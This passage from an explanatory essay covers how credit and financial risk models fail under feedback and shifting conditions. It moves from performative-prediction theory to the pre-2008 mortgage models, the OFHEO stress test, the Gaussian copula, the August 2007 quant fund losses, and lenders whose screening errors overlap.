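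Because Pₜ moves, the stable model moves too, and retraining has to follow it. Each round of retraining now multiplies the distance to that round's stable model by at most (1 − αₜ)εβ/γ. The extra factor appears because only a share 1 − αₜ of the data responds to the lender. The condition for retraining to keep closing in on its target becomes

ε < γ / ((1 − α) β)

where α is the smallest outside share in any round. If half the data never respond to the model, the lender can tolerate twice as much feedback. The lender with a multiplier of 1.2, whose predictions ran away, would settle down if half its borrowers were unaffected by what it predicts.

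Closing in on a target is of limited use if the target keeps moving away. Lee and Zrnic measure the cost by regret, which is the deployment risk of the models the lender actually used, minus that of each round's stable model, added up over all rounds. They prove that the regret of retraining is at most a constant times

initial distance from the stable model + total distance the stable model has moved

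The constant grows as feedback approaches the limit. If Pₜ never changes, the stable model stops changing once α does, and the total regret stays bounded no matter how many rounds the lender continues. If Pₜ changes substantially every round, the bound grows each time.

Lee and Zrnic also bound how far the stable model can move in one round. The bound rises with the outside share, the change in Pₜ, and any change in the outside share. It also rises with the strength of feedback, so feedback can amplify an outside shift. These are all upper bounds, and Lee and Zrnic leave open how close actual regret comes to them in the worst case.

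The comparison so far is with stable models, which may be far from the best. Lee and Zrnic analyse a method for a lender that wants to follow the optimal model instead. The lender deploys two slightly different models, one to each half of the population, and moves towards whichever has the lower loss. The method's regret also depends on how far the optimal model moves, and it grows with the number of parameters. A large outside share makes the optimal model easier to find, because the lender's own feedback distorts the loss less, but it may also make that model harder to follow.

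### Retraining while employers adopt AI

Lee and Zrnic do not discuss AI adoption, but their mixture fits it fairly naturally. Suppose a fifth of a lender's borrowers have office jobs and fixed-rate loans. The lender's predictions no longer affect what they pay, so their default rate, m, depends only on what their employers do. The other four fifths behave as in the earlier example. The lender predicts a single rate for everyone and retrains each year, and the actual rate is:

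0.8 × (2% + 0.5 × predicted rate) + 0.2 × m

If m is 4%, the stable prediction is 4%. If AI then raises m to 10%, that change alone adds 1.2 percentage points to the overall default rate. But the lender responds by predicting more defaults and charging the other borrowers more, so the stable rate rises by 2 points, to 6%.

The lender's experience on the way there depends on how fast employers act. The table compares a jump to 10% in year 1 with a rise of one percentage point a year for six years.

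| Year | Sudden: predicted | Sudden: actual | Gradual: predicted | Gradual: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00% | 5.20% | 4.00% | 4.20% |
| 2 | 5.20% | 5.68% | 4.20% | 4.48% |
| 3 | 5.68% | 5.87% | 4.48% | 4.79% |
| 4 | 5.87% | 5.95% | 4.79% | 5.12% |
| 5 | 5.95% | 5.98% | 5.12% | 5.45% |
| 6 | 5.98% | 5.99% | 5.45% | 5.78% |

Retraining fits the model to last year's borrowers, so it works when this year's borrowers are similar. Under gradual adoption, the lender's predictions always lag slightly, but never by more than about a third of a percentage point. Under sudden adoption, they are off by 1.2 points in the first year, and retraining cannot prevent this error because the data that would show the change do not exist yet.

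The stable rate moves from 4% to 6% in both cases, so the total movement in Lee and Zrnic's bound is the same. The yearly shortfalls also eventually add up to 2 points in both cases. But a bank holds capital to survive its worst year, which is nearly four times as bad when adoption is sudden.

Retraining corrects the lender's predictions after a single jump in m, but never does if the jumps keep coming. If m alternated between 4% and 10% every year, perhaps because employers cut staff and then hired them back, the lender would eventually predict 4.6% in years when 5.4% of borrowers defaulted, and 5.4% in years when 4.6% did. It would do better to stop retraining and predict 5% every year. A series of new AI systems, each replacing a different occupation, could have a similar effect, since the lender would always be retraining on data about the previous occupation.

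The share of exposed borrowers may grow as well. If it doubled to 40% while m stayed at 10%, the stable rate would rise again, from 6% to 7.4%.

The weaker convergence condition may be falsely reassuring here because it relies on the outside group being insensitive to the lender's predictions. A borrower whose employer has just automated her job may be especially sensitive to a higher monthly payment. In that case AI would strengthen the feedback as well as adding an outside shift, and both would act on the same person. A weighted average of separate groups cannot represent this, and Lee and Zrnic suggest extending the theory beyond such mixtures.

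Their credit-scoring simulation illustrates the trade-off. They fitted a simple statistical model of the population to real records of credit-card customers, and assumed that some customers would alter their traits to improve their scores while an outside group would not. Retraining did worse with a larger outside group when they redrew the group's average traits at random every round, but better with a larger group when they kept those traits fixed. The size of an outside shift is therefore little help in predicting whether retraining will work, unless one also knows whether the shift has stopped.

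### Ranges that are too narrow

Conformal prediction is a popular way for a lender to add a range to a single-number prediction. The modeller takes cases that were not used to fit the model, measures the model's error on each, and makes the range just wide enough to have contained, say, 90% of the true outcomes. Whatever the model, the range will also contain about 90% of future outcomes if future cases come from the same process as the past ones, but deployment feedback breaks that condition.

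Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, tested such ranges in credit scoring, using borrower records from a public data set and simulating people changing their traits in response to the model. When the simulated response was strong, ranges based on the historical records contained the true outcome well under 90% of the time. Their width hardly changed as the response grew, so a lender could not have detected the problem from the ranges alone. Mahrous and Di Pietro then retrained the model until it was close to stable, deployed it, and set the ranges from fresh data. This kept coverage near 90% but made the ranges much wider.

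Their theory has a threshold like the one for retraining. Let L be the most that the probability of any event can change when the model changes by one unit. If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every possible population of that kind unless it sometimes returns a range that includes every possible outcome. This is a worst-case result, so a particular lender above the threshold might still do well, but collecting more data won't solve the problem in general. Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend that such a lender make its decisions depend less on the predictions.

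Below the threshold a guarantee is possible, but the lender needs about 1/(1 − L)² times as much data, which is 4 times as much when L is 0.5 and 100 times as much when L is 0.9. The lending formula shows why. With a multiplier of 0.5, base rates of 2% and 2.1% lead to stable rates of 4% and 4.2%. With a multiplier of 0.9, they lead to 20% and 21%, so an error of 0.1 percentage points in the base rate becomes an error of 1 point in the stable rate. To keep the final error the same, the lender has to measure the base rate 10 times as precisely, which takes 100 times as many loans.

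They also work out L for a bank that lends to everyone above a cut-off score between 0 and 1. Here L is the effect of a loan on the chance of default, multiplied by how densely applicants cluster around any one score. If a loan changes that chance by 10 percentage points and applicants are spread evenly, L is only 0.1. With the same effect, L is 0.5 if half of all applicants have scores within a band 0.1 wide. Feedback should therefore be stronger for a bank whose typical applicant scores close to the cut-off.

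The 90% is an average over all borrowers, so a range could hold for the loan book as a whole but fail badly for office workers, the people an AI shock would be most likely to hit.

### Errors that carry over

Even a lender close to the stable model has only a sample of loans, so it cannot know the stable parameters exactly. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, show how to calculate a confidence interval for them. The difficulty is that an error in this year's model affects which borrowers the lender gets, and so affects next year's model as well. For a model with one parameter, the variance of its error follows

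next variance = g² × current variance + new sampling variance

where g is how much the next model moves when the current one moves by a small amount. In the lending example g is 0.5, and the standard error settles about 15% above what a single year's sample would suggest. If g were 0.9 it would be 2.3 times as large.

Gao and colleagues tested this on a simulated lending market. Their lender charges more when it predicts more defaults, and the higher price drives away the safer borrowers, who can presumably borrow elsewhere. The link between a borrower's risk score and default never changes, but the lender's model is too simple to match it exactly, so the best version of the model depends on who applies.

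A simulation of 10,000 histories compared three 95% intervals. The simplest comes from fitting the model once and ignoring feedback. The other two come from repeated retraining, one with an allowance for inherited error and one without.

| Share of intervals containing the stable parameter | Mild feedback | Strong feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted once | 81.98% | 4.43% |
| Retrained, inherited error ignored | 95.23% | 92.11% |
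| Retrained, inherited error included | 95.24% | 96.60% |

The interval from a single fit does very badly under strong feedback because the lender ends up with different borrowers from those the model was fitted to. It still contains the best model for the initial borrowers about 95% of the time, as it should. Retraining removes most of the problem. Allowing for inherited error makes no real difference under mild feedback and a modest difference under strong feedback, so it is probably a refinement for most lenders.

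A lender has to estimate g to make that allowance. Gao and colleagues propose deploying slightly altered versions of the model and seeing how the data change. In their lending simulation, they also gave the method the correct general form of the borrowers' response, which a real lender would have to guess.

All the credit experiments in this literature have the same gap. Perdomo and colleagues, Lee and Zrnic, and Mahrous and Di Pietro started from real credit records but made up the rule for how borrowers respond, and Gao and colleagues invented the whole market. Their experiments are good evidence that the theorems describe what happens when feedback has a given strength, but not evidence of how strong it is at any actual bank. A bank cannot simply look up the answer in its old loan files either. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025) prove in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*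 that data from before deployment are not enough if the response could take any form.

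## How mortgage risk models failed before 2008

Unlike the simulated credit markets, the US mortgage crisis that began in 2007 left records of how real lenders and borrowers behaved. Economists have since rebuilt several of the models that investors and regulators relied on and compared their predictions with what borrowers did.

### How selling loans changed who got them

Subprime mortgages are home loans to people with poor credit records. A lender can keep such a loan or securitise it, which means pooling it with others and selling investors the right to the borrowers' payments. US lenders securitised about 30% of new subprime loans in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) argue in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* that this growth removed lenders' reason to look closely at borrowers, and that default models fitted to earlier loans failed partly as a result.

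Information about a borrower is hard if a lender can document it and pass it on to investors, and soft otherwise. Hard information includes the borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio (LTV), which is the size of the loan as a percentage of the home's value. A loan officer's suspicion that an applicant is about to lose her job is soft information. Gathering soft information takes time, and a lender that keeps its loans will spend that time on applicants whose scores leave real doubt.

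Suppose, with invented amounts, that an interview reveals that an applicant with an acceptable credit score is likely to default. The lender expects to lose $10,000 if it makes the loan and keeps it, but to gain $5,000 if it sells the loan, because investors see only hard information such as the credit score. If the lender sells 35% of its loans, about the average for 1997–2000, it can expect to lose $4,750 on this one, so it rejects the applicant. If it sells 70%, about the average for later years, it can expect to gain $500, so it makes the loan despite the interview. The lender then has little reason to keep interviewing applicants.

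In Rajan and colleagues' theoretical model, investors realize that lenders have stopped interviewing borrowers, so they pay less for every loan with a given credit score. The lower price does not lead lenders to resume the interviews, because investors cannot check what a lender learned from one.

A default model fitted to the earlier loans then underpredicts defaults. Suppose 100 applicants have the same score and LTV, but 80 have a 5% chance of default and 20 have a 50% chance. A lender that interviews them turns away 15 of the risky ones, and on average 7.6% of the remaining 85 default. A lender that skips the interviews accepts everybody, and on average 14% default. A model fitted to the first lender's loans would predict 7.6% for both. This is an example of the Lucas critique in which lenders, rather than borrowers, change their behavior.

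Loan records do not show soft information directly, so Rajan and colleagues looked for signs of it in interest rates. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained only about 3% of the variation in rates on new loans in 1997, but 50% in 2006. Rates also became more similar among borrowers with the same score, especially at low scores, where an interview adds the most information. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that cheaper funding led lenders to knowingly take on riskier borrowers, because lenders would then have charged those borrowers more and rates would have spread out.

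*The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), the journal version of the same work, also found that the interest rate became a worse predictor of default as securitisation grew. A rate reflects an underwriter's opinion of a borrower only if the underwriter still forms one. This change would have made the default model described earlier less accurate, because it treated a low interest rate as a sign of safety.

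### How far the early model missed

To measure how badly such models failed, Rajan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 267,511 loans from 1997 to 2000. The predictors included credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate and type of loan. They let each predictor's effect differ between full-documentation loans, whose borrowers proved their income and assets, and low-documentation loans, whose borrowers did not prove their income. They then used the model to predict defaults within two years on loans from 2001 to 2006.

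They also ran a version of the model that was refitted every year on all earlier loans since 1997, separately for the two kinds of documentation. The last two columns of the table give that version's shortfall (actual minus predicted defaults, in percentage points).

| Year of loan | Predicted, 1997–2000 model | Actual | Refitted: low-documentation shortfall | Refitted: full-documentation shortfall |
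|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 10.6 | 5.9 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 20.1 | 9.8 |

The original model's predictions fell by more than a third between 2001 and 2006, while actual defaults doubled. The predictions fell partly because borrowers' average credit score rose from 611 to 636. The model also treated a low interest rate as a sign of safety, and rates were low across the market for much of this period. It underpredicted defaults most for borrowers with low scores. Among 2006 loans, a score 70 points lower was associated with an underprediction about 8 percentage points larger.

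Refitting the model every year reduced the average shortfall from 14.7 to 8.3 points for 2005 loans and from 25.5 to 15.1 points for 2006 loans, but did not eliminate it. Each year's model was still fitted to data from years when lenders sold fewer of their loans than in the year it had to predict. Rajan and colleagues warn that using a longer history would probably make the predictions worse, because it mixes data from before and after the change. That concern applies to the Basel rule requiring banks to average default rates over at least five years.

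As a check, a model fitted only to earlier loans was tested on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitisation took off. It underpredicted defaults by an average of less than one percentage point, a gap too small to distinguish from zero.

The main comparison is still between years, so anything else that changed steadily after 2000 could be part of the error. The data also cover only securitised loans and do not record what share each lender sold. The comparison by documentation is a stronger test. Both kinds of borrower lived largely in the same postal areas, so a local slump should have hurt both, yet by 2006 the shortfall was twice as large for low-documentation loans. However, there was no such gap in 2001 or 2002, when the refitted models' predictions were already about three points too low for everyone. Lost soft information does not readily explain that early error,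 and the 2001 recession may explain it better.

### The stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy or guarantee mortgages that meet set standards of size and credit quality. By mid-2008 they owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of US home loans. From 2002 their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, required them to hold enough capital to survive a stress test covering ten bad years. Three economists, including Joseph Stiglitz, wrote that year that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Both companies reported more capital than required in all 24 quarters the test was in force. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control, and the US Treasury eventually put $187.5 billion into them.

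In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt the part of OFHEO's stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac that covered 30-year fixed-rate loans. These loans made up about three quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO's model estimated each loan's chance of default from factors including its age, its loan-to-value ratio, and the probability that the owner owed more than the home was worth. OFHEO fitted the model to loans from 1979 to 1997 and never refitted it.

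A stress test can fail because its model is wrong or because its scenario is too mild. To separate these causes, Frame and colleagues gave the model the house prices and interest rates that actually followed. It still predicted a two-year default rate of about 0.5% for late 2007 and 2008, when the actual rate was between 2% and 2.5%. They then refitted the model every quarter on the latest seven years of data, which cut the error after 2006 by about half.

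The main change was in the effect of a high loan-to-value ratio (LTV). In data from before 2000, a mortgage with an LTV above 90% was about four times as likely to default as one with an LTV below 60%. By the end of 2008, it was sixteen times as likely. Adding new predictors improved the refitted model further. It predicted the 2006 and 2007 surge in defaults one quarter ahead, though it then predicted too many. Most of this improvement came from adding local unemployment and replacing regional house prices with county ones.

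OFHEO's stress test scenario copied the path of house prices in a group of south-central states between 1984 and 1993. In the scenario, prices fell 11% from peak to trough, compared with almost 18% nationally after 2006. They also rose 2% over the first two and a half years of the test, when new loans are most likely to default.

Figures from Frame and colleagues allow a rough comparison of how much the old parameters and the mild scenario each contributed to the total error, though the paper does not make this split itself. Refitting the model raised the forecast ten-year default rate by one to three percentage points up to 2006, and by about six points by the end of 2008. Replacing OFHEO's house prices with the actual ones raised it by about two points throughout. The two faults therefore contributed about equally until the crisis began, after which the old parameters contributed more.

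The failure to refit the model and the mild scenario delayed the warning equally. OFHEO's version did not project losses above the 0.45% minimum capital requirement until the third quarter of 2008, when the companies collapsed. Either refitting the model or using the harsher scenario alone would have produced that warning in the fourth quarter of 2007. With both changes and the extra predictors, projected losses were already 0.67% in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the collapse.

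The test also counted only loans the companies already held, a weakness that no refitting would have fixed. Over half of the companies' loans that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not have included them. OFHEO and other policymakers had considered adding future loans, but decided that any assumption about their number and quality would be too speculative.

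OFHEO had reasons not to change the model. The law required that anyone with the relevant data be able to reproduce the test, so OFHEO published every equation and parameter, which made each change administratively slow. OFHEO also depended on Congress for its budget, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. Frame and colleagues add that a fixed, published model would have let the companies take on risks that it measured badly. They offer no direct evidence that the companies did this, but if so, it would be deployment feedback from a regulator's model.

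### Default correlation and the Gaussian copula

The rating agencies also had to estimate how likely many borrowers were to default together. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of loans or bonds whose payments the issuer divides into ranked slices called tranches. The junior tranche takes the first losses. The senior tranche loses money only if so many borrowers default together that the tranches below it become worthless.

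*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) illustrates the effect of default correlation with two $1 bonds, each with a 10% chance of paying nothing. The issuer sells a junior and a senior claim of $1 each against the pair, and the senior claim fails only if both bonds do. If defaults are independent, this happens 1% of the time. If the bonds always default together, it happens 10% of the time, and dividing the pair into tranches gives the senior claim no protection. Default correlation measures where a pair of bonds lies between these extremes. By the paper's formula, a correlation of 0.2 gives the senior claim a 2.8% chance of failure, nearly three times as high as with independent bonds.

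For larger pools, the agencies' rating software used versions of the Gaussian copula. A copula is a function that combines separate probabilities, such as each borrower's chance of default, into the probability of joint outcomes. *The Formula That Killed Wall Street* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2013) traces the model's history through documents and 114 interviews. The probability theorist Oldrich Vasicek built the first version in finance between 1987 and 1991. David X. Li later added the timing of defaults. He borrowed the copula from actuaries who used it to price joint annuities, because the death of one spouse can raise the other's risk of dying.

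In Vasicek's version, every borrower has a hidden score:

X = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Z

M is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and Z is the borrower's own luck. Both follow the standard bell curve. The borrower defaults if X falls below a threshold c, set so that this happens as often as the PD implies. The parameter ρ is the correlation between any two borrowers' scores, which is a different number from the correlation between their defaults. In a very large pool of similar loans, individual luck averages out, and the default rate depends only on the economy:

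default rate = Φ((c − √ρ × M) / √(1 − ρ))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x.

In a hypothetical pool, each loan has a PD of 5% and investors recover half of any loan that defaults. The senior tranche loses money once losses exceed 10% of the pool, which happens when the default rate exceeds 20%. The second column of the table shows the default rate when M = −2, an economy so bad that only about one in 44 is worse.

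| Correlation, ρ | Default rate in a very bad economy | Chance that the senior tranche loses money | Average loss on the senior tranche |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14% | 0.37% | 0.006% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 2.3% | 0.08% |
| 0.3 | 26% | 4.3% | 0.21% |

The pool's average loss is 2.5% in every row. Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.2 only moves losses from junior to senior investors, but it makes the senior tranche six times as likely to lose money and multiplies its average loss by about twelve. An error in the PD can increase the senior tranche's risk even more. If the PD is really 10%, the tranche's chance of a loss is 6.3% with a correlation of 0.1 and 12% with a correlation of 0.2.

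MacKenzie and Spears report that Vasicek had almost no direct data on how companies' fortunes moved together, and that these correlations were still difficult to estimate twenty years later. There were even less data for subprime mortgages because large-scale subprime lending was so recent. Pools often held mortgages from similar places and years, which should have suggested a high correlation.

Repackaging made these errors worse. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, each with a 5% chance of default over five years. They divided each pool into three tranches, then combined the 40 middle tranches into a new pool and divided it the same way. When they raised the chance of default to 10%, the expected payoff of the original senior tranche, which had a 12% cushion against losses, fell by only 0.01%. The middle tranche of the repackaged pool, which had earned the top rating,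 AAA, lost half its expected payoff.

By 2006, tranches from earlier securitizations backed 55% of CDOs, up from 2.6% in 1998. Mortgage CDOs were especially exposed because many of the mortgage securities in them were already tranches. In 2007 the rating agency Moody's downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in CDOs of asset-backed securities, including 14% of those it had originally rated AAA.

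### What went wrong

These failures have several explanations, which imply different remedies. Rajan, Seru and Vig argue that lenders adapted and the link between recorded traits and default changed. Other economists, including Gerardi and Willen, argued in 2008 that people in the market could have worked out how house prices affected foreclosures, but thought a large fall in prices unlikely. On that view, the models were reasonably sound, but the assumed path of house prices was wrong. The journalist Felix Salmon blamed incentives, writing in *Recipe for Disaster* (2009) that people largely ignored warnings about the copula's limitations because it was making them so much money.

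One year of high defaults cannot show whether the predicted default probability was wrong, or was right and the economy was exceptionally unlucky. The model fitted to 1997–2000 predicted that 7.7% of 2006 borrowers would default, and 33.2% did. If 7.7% had been the right probability, Vasicek's formula puts the chance of a default rate that high at about 1 in 1,500 with a correlation of 0.1, but about 1 in 100 with a correlation of 0.2.

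The model was also too optimistic when the economy was doing well. Rajan and colleagues found that it underpredicted defaults for every year from 2001 to 2004, although national house prices did not fall in the two years after those loans began. They then gave their model, which was refitted each year, the future change in house prices in each state, which no forecaster could have known. The shortfall in predicted defaults fell from 8.3 to 4.9 points for 2005 and from 15.1 to 6.1 for 2006, so house prices explain only about 40% of the 2005 error and 60% of the 2006 error. OFHEO's original model did worse on the same test, missing at least three quarters of defaults even with the correct house prices.

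The results for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac give the scenario explanation more support in one respect. Once Frame and colleagues had refitted the model and added local conditions, it predicted the surge well if it had the right house prices. Credit scores and documentation made little difference. Lenders' adaptation probably mattered less for these loans, which had to meet the companies' standards. Only around 10% of them had reduced documentation in 2005, compared with 43% of the subprime loans that Rajan and colleagues studied.

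The effects of lenders' behaviour and house prices may also be hard to separate, because lending affected prices. Coval and colleagues argue that investors' demand for CDOs made borrowing unusually cheap and fuelled the housing bubble. If so, part of the fall in prices was a delayed effect of the same securitisation that had changed lenders' behaviour. Rajan and colleagues accept that lenders' behaviour and house prices may have reinforced each other, but do not try to measure this effect.

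Rating agencies clearly had a financial incentive to ignore the danger. Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from rating structured products in 2006. In March 2007, the investment firm First Pacific Advisors learned that a model used by the agency Fitch assumed that house prices would always rise. It is harder to prove that people knowingly ignored the danger. Rajan and colleagues checked whether AAA tranches had more protection in the pools where their model later missed most defaults, as they should have if the agencies foresaw the problem. They found at best a weak relationship, which is consistent with the agencies either not seeing the danger or choosing to ignore it.

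Incentives explain why people left the errors in place better than they explain why the errors arose. OFHEO could have refitted its model at any time with data and methods it already had, but the law and its dependence on Congress made that unattractive. OFHEO's incentives did not, however, make loans with a high LTV sixteen times as likely to default. The copula's role was similarly limited, because it turned estimated default probabilities and correlations into ratings that could be no better than those estimates. MacKenzie and Spears agree that the copula was implicated in the crisis, but think Salmon's account needs qualifying.

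### What carries over to AI

In the subprime market, the models broke because of a change in lending itself. Credit scores gave investors a measure of loan quality they could check themselves, which made loans easier to sell, and lenders who sold their loans had less use for information outside the score. A regulator could have slowed this by making lenders keep a larger share of the loans they made. That rule would do little about job automation, because employers decide whether to automate, and even a bank that interviews every applicant may not learn their employers' plans.

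A closer parallel would be a lender that uses AI to approve loans it plans to sell to investors. It could cut back on loan officers and judge applicants only on information that investors can verify, as subprime lenders did. But software that reads bank statements and payslips cheaply might turn some soft information into hard information, which would reduce the original problem. Either way, an old default model could become unreliable because the lender had changed how it chose borrowers.

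Default correlation applies quite directly to job automation. Accountants at different firms in different cities have usually lost their jobs for separate reasons, so a lender could treat them as fairly independent risks. If one AI system can do all their work, they share a cause of default that barely appears in past data. This shared cause means a higher ρ in Vasicek's formula, and lending in more cities would not reduce it. The lender might have the average PD right and still underestimate the chance of a year with very high losses.

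Researchers could also reuse the documentation test, which removed most of the effect of local house prices and unemployment by comparing low- and full-documentation borrowers in the same areas. A similar test could compare borrowers in the same town whose occupations differ in AI exposure, although layoffs among office workers would eventually hurt the shops and builders they pay, and so spoil the comparison group. The test would need reliable occupation data in the loan files and enough defaults to compare.

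OFHEO could base its scenario on an earlier housing slump, though that slump proved too mild. Lenders have no earlier wave of office automation to use this way. Refitting worked for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac partly because the defaults of 2006 and 2007 were already entering the data, and the refitted model's default forecasts still rose only after a lag.

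## When many institutions use similar models

The models in the mortgage crisis gave wrong estimates, but a model that gives one institution the right estimates can also fail when many institutions act on it, because their combined decisions change prices and determine which borrowers are left for other lenders. In theory, this crowding can make the better of two models the worse one to use. The best-documented case is from August 2007 and involved funds that invested mainly in shares, not mortgages.

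### The losses of August 2007

Quantitative equity funds use statistical models to pick shares in hundreds or thousands of companies. A market-neutral fund buys the shares that its model rates highly and shorts an equal value of those it rates poorly. Shorting shares means borrowing them, selling them and buying them back later. If the whole market falls, the gain on the shorted shares should roughly cancel the loss on the shares the fund bought.

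From 7 to 9 August 2007, many of these funds suffered unprecedented losses, although US share prices rose on the first two days. Newspapers reported that some of the most consistently profitable funds had lost 5% to 30% since the start of the month. The finance chief of Goldman Sachs spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", but if returns followed a bell curve, not even one such day would be expected in the history of the universe.

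Funds rarely disclose their trades, so *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) simulates a simple strategy of the same type. Each day, the strategy buys the US shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better. Khandani and Lo assumed that a fund held $4 of shares and shorted another $4 for every $1 of its own capital, or 8-to-1 leverage.

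| Day in August 2007 | S&P 500 share index | Simulated strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | +0.62% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | +1.44% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.95% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +0.04% | +23.67% |

A fund that kept its positions all week would have lost about 2% to 6%, depending on how it adjusted their size each day. A fund that sold everything on Thursday evening would have lost about a quarter of its capital.

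Khandani and Lo think the losses started when a large fund or a bank's trading desk had to close a market-neutral portfolio quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgages. Selling its shares pushed their prices down, and buying back the shares it had shorted pushed those prices up. Other funds with the same positions lost money on both. Some then reached limits set by their lenders or their own risk managers and cut their positions too. Each cut was prudent for the fund making it, but it moved the same prices further and added to the other funds' losses.

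Friday's rebound is the best evidence for this account. If the funds' models had stopped working because something had changed at the companies, prices probably would not have bounced back the next day. The losses were also largest for some groups of medium-sized companies, where Khandani and Lo would expect such funds to trade most. The strategy could earn little on shares in the largest companies, and shares in the smallest were hard to trade in bulk.

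This could have happened even if the models were sound. Khandani and Lo imagine funds that buy every share with an odd identification number and short every share with an even one. The rule is meaningless, but if several large funds followed it and one had to close its positions quickly, all of them would lose money. Their losses would depend on how much their holdings overlapped and how fast that fund closed its positions.

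Real funds' holdings overlapped partly because the funds had found the same patterns in the same price history. Many also used risk models from the same few vendors, including MSCI Barra, Northfield and APT. Competition then led them to borrow more. The simulated strategy's average daily return, before leverage, fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006, so a fund needed almost four times as much leverage to earn the same return as in 1998.

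Khandani and Lo call their explanation tentative, since they had no fund's records and tested only one simple strategy. Their follow-up, also titled *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2011), uses data on individual trades and points to an earlier start to the selling, with a short burst on 1 August from 10:45 to 11:30 am and a longer one on 6 August that ended at 1 pm. They also infer that market-makers, who normally buy when others want to sell, temporarily withdrew money starting on 8 August, which would mean that the worst losses came partly from a shortage of buyers.

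### How a risk limit can create risk

Many financial firms limit their value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as on one day in 100. If daily returns follow a bell curve, the one-in-100 loss is about 2.33 times the size of the position times its volatility, the standard deviation of daily returns. Firms estimate volatility from past prices, and when the estimate rises, a firm already at its limit has to sell.

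Suppose a fund is at its risk limit when it holds $100 million of shares with a volatility of 1%. Bad news raises volatility to 1.25%, so the fund has to cut its position to $80 million. If no other fund is selling, the $20 million of sales will hardly affect the market, and the fund can stop there.

Now suppose many funds use the same model and limit, and volatility rises by 0.2 percentage points for every 10% of their original positions they sell.

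| Round | Measured volatility | Largest position each fund may hold |
|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 1.00% | $100 million |
| 1 | 1.25% | $80 million |
| 2 | 1.65% | $61 million |
| 3 | 2.04% | $49 million |
| Eventually | 2.43% | $41 million |

The news alone would have made each fund sell a fifth of its shares, but each ends up selling almost three fifths. More than four fifths of the rise in volatility comes from the funds' own sales. The final estimate of 2.43% is still correct, just as the lender in the earlier example correctly predicted a default rate that its own interest rates had doubled. This example leaves out the funds' losses on the shares they keep, which would reduce their capital and could force more sales.

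The economists Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin distinguish exogenous risk, which comes from outside the market, from endogenous risk, which market participants create by reacting to events and to one another. In the example, 0.25 points of the rise in volatility are exogenous and about 1.18 points are endogenous. Khandani and Lo draw a similar contrast between trading and insurance against natural disasters, since a trading strategy can become riskier as more funds use it, while hurricanes do not become more common as more insurers use the same model.

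This is close to the difference between outside shift and deployment feedback, except that the feedback now comes from everyone's combined decisions. A fund cannot remove that feedback by improving its own model. It can hold a smaller position from the start, but it then earns less in every normal year. Khandani and Lo add that even an agreement among funds to borrow less would tend to collapse, since each fund could earn more by borrowing while the others held back.

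Past data may not include a time when many funds exited a popular strategy at once, and may also show misleadingly low volatility. Many market-neutral funds buy shares that have fallen and sell shares that have risen, which dampens price movements. Khandani and Lo note that funds then used this low volatility to justify more leverage.

### Applicants that other lenders have rejected

A bank affects other lenders when the mortgage applicants it rejects apply to them instead. *Credit Markets with New Screening Technologies* (Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat, 2026) analyses this effect in a theoretical model but doesn't measure it at real lenders.

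*Equilibrium Spillover of Big Data* (2025), an earlier draft, assumes that good borrowers always repay and bad ones never do. In the model, borrowers also differ in opacity, which is how hard it is for a lender to tell which kind they are, and they do not know this themselves. They apply to the cheapest lender first and, if it rejects them, to the next cheapest. Lenders start out identical, but each chooses whether to screen, how much to spend on screening, and what interest rate to charge.

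The crucial assumption is that lenders' errors overlap. If a lender with precise screening misjudges a borrower, so does every lender with less precise screening. Farboodi and colleagues compare this with a market where lenders are just as accurate but err independently.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, 900 good and 100 bad applicants go first to a cheap lender that misjudges 20% of each kind. Those it rejects go to a careful lender that would misjudge only 10% of applicants if it assessed all 1,000.

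| | Overlapping errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap lender accepts | 720 good, 20 bad | 720 good, 20 bad |
| Careful lender accepts | 90 good, 0 bad | 162 good, 8 bad |
| Neither accepts | 90 good, 80 bad | 18 good, 72 bad |

With overlapping errors, the careful lender has no defaults, because the cheap lender has already lent to every bad borrower the careful one would have wrongly approved. However, five times as many good borrowers are left without a loan as with independent errors. Another lender could lend to all 170 remaining applicants without screening them and break even at an interest rate of 89%. With independent errors, so few good borrowers remain that the break-even rate would be 400%.

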